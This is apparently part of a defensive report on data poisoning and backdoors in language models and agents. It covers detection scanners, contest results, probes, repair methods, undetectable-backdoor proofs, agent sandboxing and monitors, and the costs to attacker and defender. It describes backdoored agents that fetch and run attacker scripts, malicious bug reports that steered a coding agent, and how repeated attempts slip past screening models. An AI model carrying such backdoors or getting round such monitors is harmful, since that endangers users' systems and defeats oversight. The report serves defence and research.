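Backdoors that respond to a subject instead of a fixed string are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on such a backdoor. Of 512 short texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. This is evidence against relying on leaked text, though it doesn't measure the scanner's recall because the researchers didn't run the full scanner.

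Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the defender already knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered the trigger in models with deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Microsoft acknowledges most of the scanner's limits. It requires the model's weights, so customers who only have access through an interface can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a larger defence. It is a sensible check for a team that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger. A positive result includes a candidate trigger the team can test, while a negative result is reassuring only about the kinds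 of backdoor the scanner tests for.

### What years of detection contests found

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a much larger test of detectors. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020 and produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

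The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models, especially when the team had clean ones for comparison, but much less well on larger models. Trigger inversion, which Microsoft's scanner uses, searches for an input that brings out the planted behaviour. It takes more computing power, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach.

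Detectors often learned the quirks of the contest. One team's early submissions did very well on the practice models but poorly on the hidden ones. Detectors built for one round often did poorly on another round's models, even when both rounds used image classifiers. Many were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the model. A company buying a detector should therefore ask how it performed on models its makers didn't train, and preferably on triggers they didn't choose.

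In the language-model rounds, a detector's score could depend heavily on the test. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by the probability that a poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one round, four teams scored 1 on a hidden set of 12 models, but every backdoor in the set worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and the worst were close to guessing.

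That is worrying because web poisoning can leave weak backdoors, as it did with Hu and colleagues' rare trigger. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. Reese and colleagues made all of their large language models by fine-tuning existing ones, so the contests provide little evidence about poison that was there from the start of pretraining.

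False positives were a problem for the teams throughout. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and a detector may report it as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker could exploit them, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the model.

Teams in a separate 2023 contest had a similar difficulty with language models. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), they found it much easier to construct inputs that produced the bad output than to recover the triggers the organisers had planted. The best scores for recovering the triggers were about 0.16, no better than a simple method based on random sentences achieved. Any input that reliably causes dangerous behaviour may be enough for a defender deciding whether to reject a model, but not for an investigator trying to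 find out who planted what.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) had more success by giving the defender more information. In its scenario, an authority orders a model from a training service and knows exactly what data and recipe the service should use. The authority trains fewer than 30 clean and poisoned models and checks which group the delivered model resembles. The method often separated clean from poisoned image classifiers completely. It doesn't help a developer who suspects the data itself, because every reference model would contain the same poison. Training dozens of copies is also rarely practical for a large language model.

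### Catching a backdoor as it activates

A defender can also monitor a running model for signs that a backdoor has switched on. Reese and colleagues did this with linear probes. They recorded the model's internal activations on triggered and clean inputs, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. A new input whose activations lie far along that direction is suspicious.

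The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.94 on average on the same scale from guessing to perfect. The average was 0.998 when the planted output had come immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.87 when it could come anywhere later in the text. To build these probes, Reese and colleagues needed examples of the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier probes that scored above 0.99 on *Sleeper Agents* models. Some of these probes were built from general contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger. The backdoors in those models were strong, so the same probes may not catch a weak backdoor from the web. But using a probe doesn't require finding the trigger first, which is the hardest part of scanning.

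### Removing a backdoor without damaging the model

A developer who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but may not have another. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which post-training sometimes does anyway. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and fine-pruning combines the two methods.

Pruning requires knowing which neurons matter, which can be difficult to tell. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers separated the models' activations into many simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the language switch, while removing certain others suppressed it. A defender who prunes whatever responds most strongly to the trigger may therefore fail to stop the behaviour.

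TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack removed by the share of ability kept:

Fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × (ability after / ability before)

For language models, the organisers measured ability with MMLU, a general knowledge test. A repair that cut attack success from 90% to 9% and the MMLU score from 60 to 57 would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The best repair of language models in the contest scored only 0.52. The formula also gives full marks for removal when the model never had a backdoor.

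Even 0.86 could be too low for an agent. If each attempt independently had the remaining 9% chance of success, an attacker with 32 tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current repair can guarantee that a backdoor is completely gone.

Developers can try to remove a backdoor without knowing anything about its trigger. One method, SEAM, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then teaches it the real task again from a small set of correct examples. This worked well on image and language tasks with a limited set of answers. It seems unlikely to work on the 13-billion-parameter model, whose general abilities came from 260 billion tokens and can't be restored from a small sample. Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, trains the model to behave well while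 the developer disturbs its internal activations. Compositional Threat Analysis reports that this also improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

### What a repair costs a clean model

Researchers usually measure the damage a repair does by how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that this figure combines several effects. For each poisoned image classifier, they trained a nearly identical twin with at most ten poisoned images in its training data and no working backdoor, then applied the same repair to both. Any accuracy the twin lost was therefore not caused by removing a backdoor.

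| Repair | How it works | Points lost by poisoned model | Points lost by clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains on clean examples | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes little-used neurons, then fine-tunes | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU | Trains the model to resist artificial triggers | 3.85 | 5.70 |

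These figures are for BadNets, an attack that uses a simple visual pattern as its trigger. The poisoned models started about two points below their twins, which explains how fine-pruning could slightly improve the poisoned models while making the twins worse. Another method, ABL, lowered the twins' scores by 33 points and left them practically useless.

The twin's loss matters most to a team that repairs every downloaded model as a precaution, because most of those models are probably clean. If p is the probability that a model has a backdoor:

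Expected loss = (1 − p) × loss of a clean model + p × loss of a poisoned model

With p at 1%, the expected loss is 0.14 points for fine-tuning and 5.68 for I-BAU. This difference favours routine fine-tuning only if it works. Fine-tuning and two similar repairs cut attack success to 5% or less in all 33 BadNets cases, but in only one of 69 cases across four other attacks.

Xu and colleagues also found a fault in BackdoorBench, a widely used set of tests. For three of its 16 attacks, the learning rate never declined as it should have, so the poisoned models were undertrained. Fine-tuning then seemed to remove the backdoor and improve the model at once, but the improvement came from finishing the training. On the twins for one of these attacks, fine-tuning and similar repairs raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. After the researchers corrected the learning-rate schedule, the same repairs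 lowered it by 0.78 points.

All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, so the number of points lost won't carry over to language models. But a team can easily make the same comparison by applying its repair to a model of the same type that it has good reason to trust and measuring how much ability that model loses. If the trusted model improves instead, the repair is probably making up for incomplete training.

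### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that attackers can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

The first construction hides a check for a digital signature in the model. The attacker, who has the secret key, can change almost any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature and sets off the backdoor. Someone without the key who can only send inputs to the model can't find one on which it behaves differently from the original model, unless they can forge signatures. An inspector who reads the model's internals might still notice the check.

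The second construction survives even that inspection, but it applies to a narrower class of models, those whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution. Telling it apart from the proper one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable, so even an inspector with all the weights and training data could not detect the tampering.

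In both cases the attacker has to control the training process, not just contribute some of the data, so the proofs apply more to a dishonest model supplier than to a stranger who posts text on the web. The second proof doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way, but it does show that no general scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model.

Removal may be possible where detection isn't. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f. Then for any r:

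f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the function a model has learned should be linear, a defender with a suspicious input x can choose r at random, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is right about most random inputs, the result will usually be correct, whatever the attacker has planted. The method also works for some other kinds of function, but all of them have a mathematical structure that the defender knows in advance, and ordinary language has no such structure. Rewording a prompt before the model reads it is a loose equivalent, but it has no such guarantee and would probably leave a trigger based on meaning intact.

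### How much poison an ideal defence could tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes another theoretical limit, on defences applied during training: if a learner needs n clean samples to do a task accurately, then with N samples in total it can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. The paper proves this in several cases, but not in general.

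A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation shows where the ratio comes from. The developer divides the data into N/n groups of n samples, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned sample is in only one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If every clean model answers correctly, the majority is right as long as the attacker reaches fewer than half of the groups:

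Poisoned samples tolerated < N / (2n)

With a million samples and a task that takes 10,000 to learn, the developer trains 100 models and can tolerate 49 poisoned samples. Doubling the data doubles the number of models and roughly doubles the number of poisoned samples the developer can tolerate. If the conjecture holds, no other defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless it uses a learner that needs fewer samples.

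More data would then help a defended learner. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean data gave almost no protection, because they trained one model on everything. Extra data protects the developer only if the training method uses it to contain the poison. The benefit also requires n to stay the same. Developers usually collect more text because they want the model to learn more, which raises n as well, so the ratio may hardly change.

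In the running example, the guarantee would require 501 models to outvote 250 poisoned documents. Each model would get about 519 million tokens, which under the Chinchilla rule is enough for 26 million parameters. No developer would accept hundreds of models that small in place of one with 13 billion parameters.

The guarantee is very conservative because it assumes that a single poisoned document can corrupt a model. If the developer split the data among only three models, each would get about 83 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in each of two models would have to place about 750 in total. A filter with 67% recall would have the same effect, whereas splitting the data would require the developer to run three models, each trained on a third of it. Voting on free text is also awkward, since two good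 answers rarely match word for word. Voting might be more practical for an agent, which could run a risky command only if two of the three models proposed it. This is untested, and a filter looks like the better choice unless the poison is a kind that filters miss.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent's backdoor does the most harm when the agent carries out the planted action. Hu and colleagues consider controlling the agent's actions a more practical defence than relying on clean data, because it works the same way whatever the trigger is. They discuss several such controls but didn't test them.

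| Control | What it could stop | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands | Damage to the rest of the computer | Damage to files inside the sandbox |
| Least privilege, or only the access a task needs | Theft of keys and data that the agent can't reach | Misuse of whatever the task does need |
| List of approved commands and addresses | Contact with the attacker's server | Leaks through an approved site |
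| Human approval of risky actions | Obvious deletions, payments and downloads | Actions that look routine |
| A model that screens each action | Some suspicious actions that follow the rules | Actions that make sense only with more context |

The first three controls don't depend on recognising an attack. An agent that can't connect to unapproved addresses can't reach the attacker's server, however many times it tries. Screening is a useful addition to these fixed limits but a poor replacement for them, because repeated attempts can get past it. A screening model that stops 99% of malicious actions would let at least one of 100 attempts through 63% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Boisvert and colleagues' results suggest that 99% is optimistic, since the strongest judge they tried caught less than a third of the leaks.

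The list of allowed addresses is especially useful against the command that Hu and colleagues planted, which made the agent fetch a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace that script at any time without touching the model, so a security team that checks the address and finds something harmless can't assume it will stay harmless. If every address the agent doesn't need is blocked, the team doesn't have to judge each one.

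Approved addresses can also be risky. A coding agent may have to download packages from a public registry or send changes to a code-hosting site, and both accept uploads from anyone with an account. A team can reduce that risk by giving the agent its own copy of the packages it needs and access to a single repository. The team can also withhold passwords from any agent that browses the open web, and let agents that hold passwords read only material it has chosen.

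Human approval works only if the agent asks rarely. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands in a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. It makes more sense to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions that affect anything outside it, such as making a payment, sending a message or changing a live system. The request should come from the surrounding software and show the actual command, because a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly.

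These controls help little when the harm is in the work the agent is supposed to do. An agent that plants a subtle security flaw in a program needs only permission to edit code, and a chatbot that favours one company needs no permissions at all. Before code goes live, the team can require tests, a security scan and a review by a person or a model from a different supplier. It can also compare a chatbot's advice with that of an unrelated model on the subjects where a slant would do the most damage.

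## Deciding how much to spend on defence, and where

A developer could filter its data, scan its models, restrict its agents and have a second model review the agents' work, but few developers can afford to do all of that thoroughly. To choose, they need to know how much each defence costs, how much it raises the attacker's costs and how much damage it prevents.

### What an attacker would pay

An attacker has some costs that don't depend on the size of the attack and others that rise with every item:

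Attack cost = F + c × m

F covers work the attacker does once, such as designing the poison and writing software to post it. The attacker must place m items, and getting each one accepted costs c. The comment-route estimate for the 13-billion-parameter model depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

| | Gibberish after a trigger | Agent that runs a planted command |
|---|---|---|
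| Poisoned documents needed | 250 | 500,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Recall of the developer's filter | 90% | No extra filter |
| Pages to try | 1.9 million | 385 million |
| Comments to post | 63,000 | 13 million |
| Posting cost at 1 cent each | $630 | $130,000 |
| Posting cost at $1 each | $63,000 | $13 million |

The two prices per comment are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. Writing the text adds little to the cost. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) gives a price of $0.30 per million tokens written by a 24-billion-parameter open model. At that rate, 13 million comments of 200 tokens each would cost about $800 to write.

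The fixed cost of testing an attack can be larger than the cost of posting the poison. An attacker who wants to know how much poison an agent backdoor needs has to train some models to find out. One complete run like those of Hu and colleagues, on a model with 4 billion parameters, costs around $5,500, so ten runs would cost about $55,000. An attacker who only wants the model to produce gibberish could skip the tests and post several times more comments than necessary.

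Some of the inputs are much less certain than others:

| Unknown | Range | Effect on the posting bill |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed, for any behaviour | 250 to 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Documents needed, for the agent backdoor only | 2,500 to 500,000 | 200-fold |
| Filter's recall on this attack | 0 to 99% | 100-fold |
| Cost of one accepted comment | 1 cent to $1 | 100-fold |
| Share of its cleaned pool that the developer uses | 3% to 100% | 35-fold |

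The number of poisoned documents an attack needs affects the answer most, even when the defender is considering only one dangerous behaviour. It is also one of the few unknowns a developer can narrow with its own tests. For a gibberish backdoor that has to survive post-training, the range is only about 250 to 1,550 documents, so filter recall and the cost of posting affect the answer more than the document count does.

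### What the developer would pay

Having the same 24-billion-parameter model read all 260 billion training tokens once would cost $26,000. Adding 100 tokens of instructions and a five-token verdict for each of the 260 million documents brings the total to about $29,000. Pretraining a model on those tokens costs only about $40,000, so a thorough screening pass looks very expensive by comparison.

A rough count of the computing involved gives nearly the same answer. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to learn from it. So:

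Screening cost / training cost ≈ screener's parameters / (3 × trained model's parameters)

For a 24-billion-parameter screener and a 13-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 24/39, or 62%. This percentage falls as models grow, because a bigger model doesn't need a bigger screener.

| Model | Training tokens | One screening pass | Training cost | Screening as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter example | 260 billion | $26,000 | $40,000 | 65% |
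| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | $550,000 | $2.75 million | 20% |
| A leading system | 10 trillion | $1 million | Hundreds of millions | Under 1% |

A frontier developer can therefore afford to have a language model read everything it trains on, though that model might not recognise poisoned documents. Przymus and colleagues' best filter, which used a stronger commercial model, cost $0.00268 per item. At that price, filtering 260 million documents would cost about $700,000, or 17 times the cost of training the example model.

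Smaller developers can screen in two stages. By the formula, a classifier with 500 million parameters could read everything for about $500. Sending only the most suspicious 1% of documents to the stronger model would add about $7,000. But each stage would miss some poison. If the classifier put 90% of the poison into that 1%, and the stronger model caught 90% of the poison it received, overall recall would be 81%. The attacker would then need about five times as many comments as with no filter, compared with ten times for a single filter with 90% recall.

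A developer can easily replace the text that a filter wrongly removes, unless that text is concentrated in a few subjects. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would wrongly remove 2.6 billion tokens, which the developer could replace from a pool of trillions.

Testing three amounts of poison, with three training runs for each at $5,500 a run, would cost about $50,000, more than the example model itself. The same nine runs would cost roughly $7,500 on a model with 600 million parameters instead of 4 billion. This is a reasonable compromise for a small developer, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor took hold less often in their smaller models, so the cheaper test could make an attack look harder than it is.

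### What recovery costs

Developers save copies of a model during training, but going back to one from before the poison would preserve almost none of the run. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random, the first turns up on average 1/251 (0.4%) of the way through. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a model with poisoned pretraining data may mean training it again from scratch.

Poison in fine-tuning data takes much less time to undo than poison in pretraining data, because the developer can return to the base model and repeat only the post-training. For Olmo 3, post-training took nine of about 56 days, or roughly a sixth of the whole run.

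The developer also has to find the poison before retraining, or the new model will learn it again. For the example model, another full screening pass and another pretraining run would cost about $66,000. The developer would lose much more from having no trustworthy model in the meantime. Olmo 3 took 47 days to pretrain, and a company whose customers depend on a model can't wait that long. Keeping the previous version ready to run costs very little and helps after almost any failure. It won't help if that version was trained on the same poisoned crawl, so at least one fallback should be trained on different data.

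### A measured cost ratio

Przymus and colleagues measured how much an attack on a software agent cost the attacker and the defender. They used an open model to generate 51 misleading bug reports for private copies of five Python projects, then gave the reports to SWE-agent, which writes fixes automatically. Some reports were designed to reintroduce old security flaws, others to leak secrets or waste resources. In 46 cases (90%), the agent produced what the attacker wanted.

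| Step | Average cost per report |
|---|---|
| Writing it | $0.0003 |
| Screening it with a commercial model | $0.001 to $0.003 |
| Having the agent process it | $0.87 |

Processing a report cost nearly 3,000 times as much as writing it, and screening one cost up to nine times as much as writing it. The best filter caught only 47% of the reports, and several off-the-shelf guard models caught 10% or fewer. Przymus and colleagues conclude that the imbalance structurally favours attackers.

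The ratio is accurate, but whether the filter is worth buying also depends on how many reports are malicious. Screening a report costs $0.00268, and catching a malicious one might save $0.87. The filter catches 47% of malicious reports, so it saves an average of $0.41 on each and pays for itself once about one report in 150 is malicious. This calculation counts only the agent's running cost and ignores any honest reports that the filter blocks. Including the harm from a reintroduced security flaw would make the case for screening far stronger.

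The estimate of the attacker's costs is also incomplete, because the $0.0003 covers tokens but not accounts or the researchers' time. The study's attack sends a bug report straight to an agent, whereas poisoning a model requires getting text into a training set, which only about one web comment in 25 reaches. The study is therefore good evidence that hostile text costs almost nothing to write, but weak evidence about the full cost of poisoning.

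Combining defences helped somewhat. The best filter, together with an automated review of the finished code, flagged 35 of the 51 attacks, but a person had to interpret the review's comments.

### Do attackers have the advantage?

One argument that attackers have the advantage is that they have many ways in. A developer has to protect its web data, vendors' data, downloaded models, software packages and staff accounts. If each of these five routes independently holds against 95% of serious attempts, the chance that all five hold is 77%. An attacker who can see which route is weakest will do better than that, because they don't need to try the others.

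The attacker's costs also need not grow with the size of the target. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed roughly constant as models got larger. If that also held at frontier scale, the same few thousand comments would threaten a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Both arguments are sound but easy to overstate. The constant count is well established only for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The agent backdoor that worried Hu and colleagues most may need millions of comments. The number of routes matters more, because an attacker who uses a stolen password or a dishonest vendor avoids nearly all of the costs in the comment estimate.

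Defenders have the advantage of moving after the attacker. Once a page is in a stored crawl, its author can't change that copy, but the developer can screen it next year with a better filter. The developer can also use the same cleaned text for many models, so a $26,000 screening pass spread over ten training runs costs $2,600 a run.

The attacker can weaken this advantage by testing its poison in advance. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters before posting anything, so a developer should keep its poison filter private even if it publishes the rest of its cleaning software. If many models share one filter, poison that the filter misses can reach all of them.

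It is harder to say how much being unable to test their work hinders attackers. For fine-tuning, they can do a lot of testing on stand-ins. Muhamed and colleagues used 1,500 trial runs to choose which examples to poison, which raised average attack success on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 24% with randomly chosen examples to 77%. On Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model they could reach only through a paid interface, 200 trials were enough to get 72% success from two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones.

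But the chosen examples transferred imperfectly. For two of the planted behaviours, they beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models, and for the third, on only four. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, success fell to zero under one training method and reached 71% in some runs under another. An attacker who doesn't know how the target is trained would struggle to predict the result. For pretraining, each trial costs thousands of dollars, rather than taking a few minutes of computing, and the attacker still can't tell which comments will reach the dataset.

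Attackers seem to have the advantage wherever they have direct access, as vendors, package maintainers and thieves do. On the open web, defenders are in a better position than the low price of writing poisoned text suggests, at least against attacks that try to teach a model complicated behaviours.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models an attacker and a defender whose efforts cancel out, and finds that the outcome depends on each side's cost relative to what it stands to gain, not on cost alone. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, and the defender spends just enough to deter an attack. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and still faces an attack.

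Suppose it costs a developer $1,000 to cancel out $100 of an attacker's effort. In this model, the developer still wins if it values protecting the system more than ten times as much as the attacker values a breach. That may well be the case if the attacker is a spammer who wants a chatbot to praise a product, but probably not if it is an intelligence service that wants access to a small company's customers.

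### What falling AI prices change

Attackers and defenders buy the same AI models, which are quickly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline, of five to ten times a year.

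Falling AI prices help the defender more, because AI is a larger share of its costs. The $26,000 screening pass would cost $2,000 after one year at the faster rate, or $5,200 after a fivefold decline. At the faster rate, the attacker's cost of writing 13 million comments would fall from $800 to about $60, but posting them would still cost at least $130,000 if the cost of getting a comment accepted didn't change.

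That last condition may not hold. Agents that can open accounts and get past a website's checks could make each accepted comment much cheaper, and a tenfold fall in that price would help the attacker far more than getting the text for free. Cheaper models also write more varied poison, which is harder for a filter to recognise. On the defender's side, the benchmarks Roodman used cover mathematics, science and games of skill. A model that answers science questions for a thirteenth of last year's price won't necessarily cut the price of finding poison by as much, so a developer should measure recall again whenever it switches to a cheaper screener.

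Retraining is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Reproducing the example model's abilities a year later might therefore cost about $6,700 instead of $40,000. Attackers' trial runs would become cheaper for the same reason. Frontier developers would benefit less, because they would be replacing a current model rather than last year's.

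### How much is worth spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect something of known value. Let v be the chance that an attempted attack succeeds with no new spending, and S(z, v) the chance after the company spends z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody tries. Then:

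Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by just one dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of S in which each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

Suppose a poisoned model would cost a company $2 million, there is a 10% chance that somebody tries to poison it, and half of such attempts would succeed. The expected loss is $100,000, so the ceiling is about $37,000. If the first $10,000 of spending would halve the attacker's chance, and later spending followed the simplest of Gordon and Loeb's formulas:

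S = v / (1 + z/10,000)

Best spending = 10,000 × (√(100,000/10,000) − 1) ≈ $21,600

That spending would cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 16%. It would cover the two-stage filter and a set of small test runs, but not a full screening pass.

In Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas, protecting something very exposed is so expensive that the company should spend nothing on it. In one of their examples, with L at $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the attack's chance of success is between roughly 10% and 70%. Public web text that a developer can't realistically clean may be too exposed to be worth protecting, and the developer could do better by limiting what its agent can do.

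The 37% figure depends on several conditions:

- The company already has some security staff and systems, so new spending has no fixed cost.
- It cares only about average losses and isn't trying to avoid a rare disaster.
- It faces a single threat, and spending doesn't change how likely anyone is to attack.
- The loss isn't catastrophic, and one purchase doesn't protect several assets with related risks.

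Most of the usual assumptions about security spending don't hold for poisoning. A filter gives no protection until it is built, attackers respond to defences, and one poisoned dataset can affect every model a company makes.

The 37% bound can fail even when those conditions hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases within the original framework in which the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. Later work showed that the bound holds when S is log-convex, which roughly means that spending keeps reducing the risk but by a shrinking percentage.

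Willemson's examples involve a threat that the company can remove completely for a finite sum, and developers have such options. Stripping comments out of web pages prevents almost all attacks through comments, and blocking all unapproved addresses stops an agent from contacting an unknown server. A defence that removes a threat completely is worth buying at any price below the loss it prevents, even well above 37% of that loss. For defences that only reduce the risk, such as filters and scanners, spending above 37% is a useful warning sign. A team that wants to spend more should be able to explain which of the conditions doesn't apply.

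Estimating the loss is harder than applying the formula. *Investing in Cybersecurity* equates the potential loss with the value of the information at risk. For a model, this leaves out most of the potential loss, because a poisoned coding agent can damage its users' systems, which may be worth far more than the model. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on defence.

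### Who should pay

Several parties could stop a poisoned comment before it affects anyone. As Graf and colleagues point out, website owners decide who can post, crawl operators and developers decide what gets collected, and developers decide what to filter. The attacker controls none of these steps directly. If the parties' mistakes are independent and each blocks a share rᵢ of the poison, the attacker's work increases by:

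1 / [(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)]

If websites block 50% of an attacker's comments, a dataset maker blocks 60% of those that remain, and the developer blocks 90% of the rest, the attacker has to post 50 times as many comments to get the same number through. No party needs to be perfect. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay, makes the same point and compares well-designed security to a plane with a spare engine.

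When attackers can choose between different routes, though, the least defended one still matters most. Excellent web filtering doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen storage key of the kind that Miasma collected.

Varian's analysis explains how the costs of defence are divided. When protection depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others rely on it. Layers of filtering are an example, because the logarithm of the attacker's multiplier is the sum of each party's contribution. When protection depends on the least careful party, which is the one with the least to gain from security, nobody has a reason to do more than that party does.

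| Party | What it could pay for | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Account checks and moderation | They gain less spam, but nothing from cleaner models |
| Crawl operators | Repeat visits that reveal deleted text | They often give the data away |
| Dataset makers | A filter that protects every user | Other people bear the losses |
| Developers | Filtering, testing and retraining | They may ignore harm to users |
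| Deployers | Limits on what an agent can do | They may assume the developer has made the model safe |

Developers therefore pay for most filtering, although dataset makers could do it more cheaply. Screening a shared pool of 9 trillion tokens at $0.10 per million would cost $900,000, or $9,000 each if split among 100 developers. That is about a third of what one developer would pay to screen 260 billion tokens alone. Large developers could fund the shared screening and still save money. They should also keep private filters, because an attacker could study the shared one.

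For total-effort problems, Varian finds that the party who can reduce the risk most cheaply should bear the others' losses. For web poison, this suggests making dataset makers liable, but many are universities or charities that couldn't pay for the damage, and the threat of liability might stop them from publishing. For weakest-link problems, making one party compensate the others fails because the others then have no reason to be careful. Varian instead recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it. This suits vendors, package maintainers and deployers, because carelessness by any one of them can undo the others' work.

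### What official rules require

Public guidance doesn't yet set a precise standard of due care for poisoning. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its risk management framework are both voluntary. A company can use them to check whether its plan omits a type of attack, but it can't be in breach of them unless a contract or a law makes them binding.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It covers poisoned web datasets, including expired domains and edits timed to come just before a page is copied. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, checking it with hashes and digital signatures, restricting access and reassessing the risks regularly. The guidance is also only advice, and it sets no minimum recall for a filter. Most of its measures protect data from tampering after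 collection, so a developer could follow them carefully and still train on poison that was already in a web page when it was collected.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties that depend on the type of system. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, Article 15 requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison training data or pretrained components. The duties were originally due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so companies need to check which date applies to their systems.

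Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. All these providers must publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10²² operations, assuming six per parameter per token, or about a 500th of that threshold. That is also below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The model's developer might have no duty under the Act to look for poison unless somebody used it in a high-risk system.

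### A spending plan for a large developer

A company that pretrains its own models should pay for protections that work against many attacks before paying for detectors aimed at particular ones.

1. Secure the training data after cleaning. Hashes and restricted write access cost a few days of engineering, and without them an intruder can bypass every filter the company buys.
2. Limit what agents can do by default. Sandboxes and lists of approved addresses work even if the company's estimate of the poison count is badly wrong.
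3. Check post-training data by supplier, and buy sample answers and preference labels from unconnected vendors. A few hundred poisoned records from a vendor can do what might take millions of web comments.
4. Measure how much poison the company's own pipeline can absorb. This narrows the most uncertain number in the budget, so it should come before any expensive filter.
5. Prepare to recover. The company should keep an older model ready to run, save a copy before each stage of post-training and record which data went into each version.
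6. Screen web text in two stages, and measure recall with planted examples that the filter's designers haven't seen. Once a full pass with a language model costs less than about 1% of the training run, the company should probably do that instead.
7. Contribute to screening the shared datasets that it relies on.

If the pipeline test shows that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous command, screening should move up to third place. If half a million documents fail to do so, the company can postpone the full pass and spend more on vendors and accounts.

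### A spending plan for a small team using open weights

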